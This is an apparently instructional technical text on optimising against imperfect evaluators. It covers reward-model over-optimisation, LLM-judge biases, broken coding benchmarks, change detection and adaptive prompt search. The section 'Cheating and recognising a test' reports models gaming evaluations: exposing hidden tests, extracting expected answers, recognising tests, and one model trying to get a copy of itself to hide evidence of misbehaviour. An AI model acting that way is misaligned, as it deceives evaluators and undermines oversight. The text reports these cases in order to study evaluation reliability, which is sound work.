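A judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality the operator wants. The score is $S = X + Z$, where $X is true quality and $Z$ is the judge's error. A candidate can score high through high quality, a favourable error or both, so a search for high scores selects for favourable errors as well as quality. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse applies again, with the judge's bias in place of measurement noise. The expected share of a candidate's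 lead that is real is then $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$.

Suppose quality and bias vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-scoring of 20 prompts then scores 7.9 points above average, of which 4.0 come from quality. The best-scoring of 1,000 scores 13.8 points above average, of which 6.9 come from quality. Fresh tasks would correct an overestimate caused by noise, but not this one, because the same judge makes the same errors on the new tasks. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

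In this simple model, a longer search still finds better prompts, though their scores always overstate their quality. A longer search can find worse prompts if the evaluator makes very large errors on a few candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand contains a trick that earns the top score whatever its quality, and the evaluator scores all the others without error. Candidates with the trick are of average quality.

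| Candidates tested | Chance that one contains the trick | Winner's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.0 |

A random sample of 100 candidates would probably contain no example of the trick, so the evaluator would look flawless. The search still finds the trick because it selects for the highest score.

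### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A *reward model* gives each answer a single score and is trained on comparisons of two answers to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels.

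The researchers then optimised against the proxies either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

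With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, but their values differ between the two methods. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it does not reveal the decline.

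Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be accurate near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

They attribute $\alpha$ partly to the simple selection of errors described above, and most of $\beta$ to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The experiment cannot measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

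The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

One defence is to collect new human comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

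### Model size and search strength

In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy, the model being trained against the reward model, mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

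How much search a given amount of preference data can support remained unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality, the average gain satisfies

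$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With plenty of data, more search helps. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information for the search to use, and pushing further only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

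To test the formula, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, far more slowly than a linear relationship with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ would predict. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact form.

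A more accurate judge is not always safer to optimise against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using LLM judges of different sizes to choose between pairs of drafts. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave only the verdict. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit readers' votes, rated the stories.

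At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. When a story-writing model was trained with a thinking judge of 4 billion parameters, its gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Training had raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%, but a story-writing model trained with the untrained version finished higher, at 542. If training had stopped at the peak, the model trained with the better judge would have had the higher rating.

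The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence for the decline. The judges differed in training method as well as format, and the gold judge was an answer-only model, so it might favour stories chosen by other answer-only judges. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Among the answer-only judges, size had a clearer effect. Larger judges trained better story-writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

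These experiments suggest that an operator who picks the best of 20 prompts would over-optimise only mildly, since best-of-20 selection has a KL divergence of about 2. A system that reads the judge's comments and rewrites its prompt hundreds of times could over-optimise much more, because each rewrite can aim at whatever the judge rewards.

### Biases of LLM judges

The best-known bias concerns the order in which a judge sees two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures it by showing the same answer twice. If a judge prefers the first copy in 60% of pairs and the second in 30%, and calls the rest ties, its bias score is $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$, whereas an unbiased judge scores zero.

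Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They altered something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counted how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original request. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

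The same study found that the effect of length has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of the 2026 judges penalised it, even when the padded answer was better. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that also read images, found that length swayed these judges more than order did, and that some strongly favoured long answers. An operator therefore has to measure whether a particular judge favours long or short answers.

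Tone and citations still affect current models. The table shows how often the 2026 judges chose the clearer of two correct answers before and after Lukassen and colleagues added padding or an emotional tone to one answer.

| Judge | Original answers | After padding or change of tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |
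| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |

Some of this decline may be sound judgement. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the altered answers, and an angry or padded version may also be less clear.

Cheaper judges can bring back old biases. The study also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. All eight had a position bias, although they were instructed to ignore the order of the answers. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it.

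Asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes position bias but doubles the number of verdicts needed. Adding a different kind of judge may help less than expected, because the decision models and the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give higher scores to their own outputs, but those outputs might also be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real quality. For example, if a judge prefers its own family's answers in 60% of pairs and people prefer those answers in 55%, the bias is 5 percentage points, not 10. This bias could decide a close contest when an operator compares models from different companies using a judge from one of them.

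### Faulty tests

A program that checks answers automatically can be wrong, even though it doesn't favor long sentences. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 software problems on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured the noise between runs. These were the problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one.

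They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the description never gave, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. Another 5.1% had other faults.

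The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that were hard for a strong model. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could solve those problems fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Repeated runs can measure the noise in such scores, but they would not reveal that a test was rejecting correct work.

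Some models passed faulty problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter from the software's later release notes, which the hidden tests required. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce the text or official solution of some problems. When models can pass faulty problems from memory, the benchmark favours those that have seen it, whereas a fault that blocks all candidates equally makes them harder to tell apart.

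OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, so if 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because faults can also make a test too easy. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Strict tests may hide a good candidate from a search, but lenient tests are more dangerous because they give the search a shortcut to a high score.

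### Cheating and recognising a test

An agent that can run programs may also attack the test itself. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

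The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Each of the three rules can distort the estimate. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

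METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats. A search over prompts could therefore unintentionally increase cheating if prompts that encourage shortcuts score higher. Before deploying the winning prompt, an operator should read some of its successful runs as well as its failures.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score describes behaviour that users will never see, and a larger test of the same kind has the same error. There is evidence that models can recognise tests. While working on the SWE-bench task with the missing parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to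 get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

These observations make a good test result harder to interpret, but they do not show how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and METR gives no rate. METR is somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was open enough to catch. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A practical check for a support assistant is to compare its test results with a sample of real conversations.

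### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, the operator can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{J}_n - (\bar{J}_m - \bar{H}_m)$$

Here $\bar{J}_n$ is the judge's pass rate on $n$ conversations that only it has scored. People have also checked $m$ separate conversations, on which the judge's pass rate is $\bar{J}_m$ and theirs is $\bar{H}_m$. The difference in brackets is the judge's average error.

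Suppose the judge passes 80% of 5,000 conversations. On another 100 conversations graded by both the judge and people, the judge passes 82% and people pass 72%, so the judge overestimates the pass rate by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is $80 - (82 - 72) = 70\%$.

The correction is itself uncertain because it comes from only 100 conversations. Its uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual conversations, which can't be determined from the totals. For example, a difference of ten could mean that the judge passed ten conversations that people failed and made no errors in the other direction, or that it passed 20 that people failed and failed 10 that people passed. The table shows standard errors in percentage points.

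| Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | 100 human labels alone | With correction | With tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

With a judge that errs often, the basic formula does worse than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. The tuned version, which Chen and colleagues also analyse, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$:

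$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{H}_m + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_n - \bar{J}_m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic formula, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The best value of $\lambda$ increases as the judge's verdicts follow the human labels more closely.

In the middle row of the table, the basic correction gives a 95% interval of about 62 to 78%. This is much wider than the judge's interval of 79 to 81%, but it contains the true 70%. Ten times as many judge verdicts would barely narrow the corrected interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score describes a whole page of results.

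The method corrects the average score of one candidate. It does not show which individual verdicts are wrong, so a search that learns from those verdicts still learns from the judge's mistakes. It also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the checked conversations are a random sample. If staff check only the conversations that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong.

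An operator also cannot reuse the correction for the next candidate. In the middle row, people pass 72 conversations, and the judge passes 68 of those. People fail the other 28, and the judge wrongly passes 14 of them. The judge therefore passes 94% of good conversations and half of bad ones. If a new prompt raises the true success rate to 85% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will pass about 88%. Its bias shrinks from 10 points to 3 because there are fewer bad conversations to pass by mistake. Subtracting the old 10 points would give 78% and miss about half of the improvement.

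The judge's error rates may also change, especially if the judge helped to choose the new prompt. Suppose the prompt leaves the true success rate at 72% but makes wrong answers sound more confident, and the judge now passes 80% of bad conversations. It will pass about 90% of all conversations. Subtracting the old correction gives 80%, which looks like an eight-point gain even though the true rate hasn't changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore draws both the human-labelled and judge-labelled samples from the answers of the model under test.

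Checking 100 conversations for each of 20 prompts would take 2,000 human labels. If the judge picks one finalist and people check only that prompt and the incumbent, it takes 200. If the two samples are independent, the difference between their corrected scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so this check can expose a large false gain but is too imprecise to confirm a small one. Even without a new candidate, the correction can go out of date as users' conversations change, a problem that Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call judge drift.

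## Deciding when to adapt and which old data to keep

An adaptive system needs a way to decide when to start a search. Cully and colleagues start the hexapod's search when its performance drops by a certain amount, and the simplest option they suggest is to let the user choose that amount. They leave to future research how to set the threshold automatically and what happens if the search starts too early.

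For a robot that loses a leg, almost any threshold for triggering adaptation works, because its speed falls from 0.24 to 0.04 metres per second. A support assistant is harder to monitor because each conversation either succeeds or fails, and some failures are normal.

### Counting failures

Suppose an assistant normally fails 10% of its tasks. The operator checks 20 tasks at a time and treats six or more failures as an alarm. If nothing has changed and the tasks are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

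$$\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.011$$

If the failure rate has tripled to 30%, the same sum with 0.3 and 0.7 gives a 0.58 chance of detecting the change in any one check. The operator has a 42% chance of missing it.

| Tasks per check | Failures needed for an alarm | False-alarm chance at 10% | Alarm chance at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 76% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 58% |
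| 50 | 11 | 0.9% | 92% |

Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but causes more false alarms. Checking 50 tasks at once improves detection and reduces false alarms, but the operator has to wait for 50 results. With one check a day, even a 1.1% chance of a false alarm per check produces one about every 89 days.

### Cumulative-sum detection

Separate checks also waste information, because five failures in one block and five in the next never raise an alarm. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one task to the next. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its rule as

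$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Here $X_n$ is the result of task $n$, $f_0$ gives the probability of that result under normal conditions, and $f_1$ gives its probability after the change. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

For a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30%, each failure adds $\log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ to the sum and each success subtracts 0.25. Under normal conditions there are on average nine successes for every failure, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Suppose the threshold is 4.6 and the next eight tasks go fail, pass, pass, fail, fail, pass, fail, fail. The sum goes from 1.10 down to 0.60, up to 2.79, down to 2.54 and then up to 4.74, which raises the alarm after five failures, while the block of 20 would have needed a sixth.

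The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. A common measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the average number of results before an alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a threshold of $b$ keeps this average at $e^b$ or more, so 4.6 allows at most about one false alarm per 100 tasks. If $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false alarms, the average delay after a change is roughly

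$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results after and before the change. It is also the average amount that each task adds to the sum once the change has happened. The table applies this formula to an assistant that normally fails 10% of its tasks. The formula is an approximation that improves as false alarms become rarer.

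| Failure rate after the change | Delay with one false alarm per 100 tasks | Delay with one per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 tasks | 156 tasks |
| 30% | 30 tasks | 45 tasks |
| 50% | 9 tasks | 14 tasks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. The size of the change matters much more.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a signal whose average shifts after 500 measurements by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the shift 60 measurements after it occurred when the threshold was 2, but raised a false alarm at measurement 112 when the threshold was 1.

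No method can remove this trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes that, for a given average run length, no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. A slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible delay in the worst case if the operator knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ and the results are independent.

Nobody knows $f_1$ in advance. If the operator sets CUSUM for a rise to 30% and failures rise only to 20%, each task adds 0.02 to the sum on average, instead of the 0.15 it would add at 30%. If the failure rate is below about 19%, the sum tends to fall, and an alarm requires a chance cluster of failures. The operator therefore has to choose the smallest change worth detecting and set $f_1$ to match it.

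These methods also require knowing which tasks failed. Monitoring users' questions avoids this requirement, but changes in wording are a poor guide to harm. The time since the last update may be more useful. When Seegmiller and Preum tested models on later prompts, the models tended to lose more comparisons as the gap between their training data and the prompts grew. In one case with a gap of about four months, the older model lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. This supports regular updates even without an alarm, though updates on a schedule can't be timed to a sudden change.

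### Discarding or down-weighting old results

Once a change is confirmed, the old trial results may mislead the search. If a robot's leg has just broken, the software can discard measurements taken before the break, because they describe a different body. It can keep the simulated speeds in the repertoire, which are still a useful starting point.

Operators of support assistants rarely need to discard all their old data. If the refund period drops from 30 days to 14, they should correct or remove the test questions about refunds. The other questions remain valid, and operators can use them to check whether a new prompt has broken something else.

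If conditions drift gradually, no single date separates useful results from useless ones. One option is to give each result a weight $\lambda$ times that of the next newer one. For a simple success rate, this leaves about as much noise as an ordinary average of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ results. With $\lambda = 0.98$, that is 99 results, and a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.9 makes the estimate more current, but it is then only as precise as an average of 19 results, and the standard error rises to 10.5 points.

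### A Gaussian process that forgets

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, build forgetting into the surrogate. They assume that the performance function changes a little after every trial:

$$f_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{1-\epsilon}\;f_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;g$$

Here $g$ is a random function with the same kernel, drawn afresh after each trial, and $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the rate of change. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 each trial faces a completely new function. This is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary kernel by a factor that shrinks with the time between two trials:

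$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = k(x,x')\,(1-\epsilon)^{|t-t'|/2}$$

The usual formulas for the predicted mean and variance then apply without further changes.

Suppose the prior mean speed of a gait is 0.15 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The robot measures it once, without noise, at 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and no other trials of similar gaits, the predictions change with time as follows:

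| Trials since the measurement | Predicted speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.049 |

An old success gradually loses its influence on the gait's predicted performance. The uncertainty also increases again, which raises the gait's acquisition score and can lead the software to retest it. An ordinary Gaussian process would keep predicting 0.25.

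Bogunovic and colleagues compared gradual forgetting with deleting all the data at regular intervals. In simulations that followed their model of change, gradual forgetting had lower regret. Each deletion caused a burst of poor choices because the search had to start again.

They also tested both methods on temperatures from 46 sensors in an office, where the task was to pick the hottest sensor every ten minutes. From three days of data, they estimated $\epsilon$ as 0.03, which means the correlation between readings halves in about seven and a half hours. Over the next two days, gradual forgetting again did best. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation started well but finished barely better than choosing at random, because it relied on out-of-date readings.

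An operator with few trials usually has to guess $\epsilon$. In the simulations, regret rose slowly as the guess went above the true value, but quickly once the guess fell well below it. It is therefore safer to forget old data too fast than too slowly.

The model suits steady change better than a sudden break. Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, combine Bayesian optimisation with change detection, so the operator does not have to estimate $\epsilon$. The software treats conditions as fixed until a measurement $y_t$ is too far from its prediction:

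$$|y_t - \mu(x_t)| > \sqrt{\rho}\,\big(\sigma(x_t) + \sigma_n\big)$$

where $\sigma(x_t)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\rho$ grows slowly with the number of trials since the last reset. The software then deletes its data and starts again. If the operator accepts a 10% risk of ever raising a false alarm, $\sqrt{\rho}$ is about 4 at the tenth trial. For a gait with a predicted speed of 0.24, an uncertainty of 0.02 and noise of 0.005, the alarm goes off if the speed falls below about 0.14.

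This test checks only the candidate that has just run. If the current gait works as well as before but another has become much better, the software cannot detect the improvement until it tries the other one.

### Limits under continual change

If conditions never stop changing, no search can permanently settle on the best candidate. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that, under their model and for sufficiently smooth kernels, any method's expected cumulative regret over $T$ trials grows at least in proportion to $T\epsilon$. The average regret per trial therefore never shrinks to zero. This holds even if the method learns every candidate's performance after each trial, because the best candidate may have changed by the next trial.

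It is less clear how close a method can get to this limit. For a squared exponential kernel, they prove that gradual forgetting keeps the average regret below a multiple of $\epsilon^{1/6}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) improves this to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for expected regret. If conditions change sixteen times more slowly, the new bound halves, whereas the older one falls by only 37%. The theoretical minimum falls by a factor of sixteen, so a wide gap remains between the proven bounds and what might be possible.

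Mandl and Kekkonen also show that the weight on uncertainty in the upper confidence bound can stay constant, while earlier proofs required it to keep growing. They point out that longer intervals between trials have the same effect as faster change. An operator who tests one prompt a week therefore has to discount old results more per trial than one who tests every hour.

The limit depends on change continuing at a steady rate. Brunzema and colleagues note that if the total amount of change is limited, average regret can still approach zero. A robot that loses a leg and then stays the same is closer to this case.

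### Recalibrating an LLM judge

Kleinkop and colleagues tested triggers and updates together on LLM judges. Their framework, PromptOps, makes four separate decisions: when to update the judge's prompt, which optimisation method to use, which past records to give it, and how to change the prompt.

The judges scored conversations with online-shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. People had already rated these conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The target was the average of the human ratings, and the error was the mean absolute difference from it. The prompt that every run started from asked only about bias, so some of the later improvement may come from the judges learning what else the ratings covered. Each stream contained 500 conversation turns. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4, and there were five optimisation methods:

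- GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reviewing failed attempts;
- SIMBA, which adds rules or worked examples drawn from earlier attempts;
- Rubric Synthesis, in which a stronger model writes twelve new scoring guides and the software keeps the best of these and the current one;
- two methods that only choose worked examples, one by simulated annealing and one with the same kind of estimator as MIPRO.

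The researchers screened 23 versions and combinations of these methods and kept six for each judge. They built streams in which the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. Scheduled updates came at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the judges had to score 51 turns between the shift and the next update.

The table shows how much lower the GPT judge's error was with the optimised prompt than with the original. Low–First and Split are two of the three types of stream. Each figure is the median of three runs, and a negative figure means the optimised prompt did worse.

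| Stream and method | Turns 164–214, before the shift | Turns 215–265, just after it | Turns 266–417, after the next update | Turns 418–500, after the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–First, Rubric Synthesis | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Low–First, GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Low–First, GEPA then example selection | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Split, Rubric Synthesis | 55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | 35.8% |
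| Split, GEPA | 46.4% | −9.2% | −10.4% | 26.6% |
| Split, GEPA then example selection | 56.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 19.3% |

Rubric Synthesis had one of the largest advantages before the shift and the largest losses after it. On the Split streams, its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10, rose again to 1.33 after an update that should have helped, and fell to 0.44 by the end. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too specialised to the earlier turns, but say that their experiments do not establish this.

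The choice of records may explain why the first update after the shift made things worse. By default, the software writes new prompts using the records since the last update and compares those prompts on the batch before that. At turn 265, the comparison used turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the software could have selected a prompt that suited the old conditions. At turn 417, about half of the comparison records came from after the shift, and the judges recovered. The study did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests that an operator should compare candidates on recent records after a change.

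The outcome also depended on the type of shift and on the judge. On the third type of stream, all six methods increased their advantage over the original GPT prompt immediately after the shift. With Gemma on the Low–First streams, example selection alone kept nearly all of its advantage, which fell from 39.7% to 39.5%. Across all the streams, every method ended with a lower median error than the original prompt, though most did not regain their full advantage.

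### Scheduled and triggered updates

Kleinkop and colleagues then replaced the schedule with a trigger that starts an update when the average error over recent turns reaches a threshold. After each update, the trigger must collect a full window of new results before it can start another. The table gives the median error over whole Low–First streams with the GPT judge.

| When updates happen | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
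|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 turns, error of 0.4 or more | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 turns, error of 0.6 or more | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 turns, error of 0.4 or more | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 turns, error of 0.6 or more | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The most sensitive trigger worked best for both methods, reducing GEPA's error from 0.59 to 0.49. The size of this gain is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives an error of 0.55 for scheduled GEPA on the same type of stream.

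Better timing may not be the only reason for the gain. Even before the shift, the scheduled judges had median errors of 0.39 for GEPA and 0.37 for Rubric Synthesis, so normal variation could easily push a 20-turn average over 0.4. This trigger also started the most updates, and could have started up to 25 in a stream, compared with six on the schedule. A fairer test would compare it with a schedule with the same number of updates.

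The trigger experiment covered only two methods, one type of stream and one judge. The whole study used a single dataset and three runs per condition. It also assumed an accurate human rating was available immediately after every turn. If people rated only one turn in ten, a window of 20 ratings would cover 200 turns, and a quick trigger would lose most of its advantage. Real ratings can also arrive late or contradict each other.

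### When not to adapt

An alarm can go off when conditions have not changed. Suppose one in every 50 blocks of 20 tasks comes after a real rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30%, and six or more failures in a block set off the alarm. In 1,000 blocks, there will be about 12 correct alarms and 11 false ones, so an alarm is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Checking another 20 tasks after an alarm helps a great deal. The chance that the change is real rises to 98% if six or more of those tasks fail, and falls to 31% if fewer do.

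A second check also helps to rule out disturbances that pass quickly. Suppose a patch of mud slows the hexapod to 0.04 metres per second, and a 66-second search would find a gait that reaches 0.21. If the patch is 3 metres wide, the robot can cross it in 75 seconds with the old gait. Searching and then crossing would take about 80 seconds, ignoring any progress during the trials. The search saves time only if more than about 3.3 metres of mud remain. Once the robot is back on firm ground, its old gait may be the best again, so the software should keep it.

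Sometimes the change is real but there is too little evidence to choose how to adapt. A support team may have only 20 recent questions with reliable answers, far too few to tell which of two similar prompts works better. In that case, it is better to collect more answers before searching for a new prompt.

A safe fallback gives the operator time to do this. A robot can stop, and an assistant can pass questions on the affected topic to staff. These responses are easy to reverse, so they can have a lower alarm threshold than a full search. In the CUSUM example, the operator might send doubtful cases to staff when the sum reaches 3 and start testing new prompts only at 4.6. If the failures began just after an update to the system, restoring the previous version is usually the first thing to try, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
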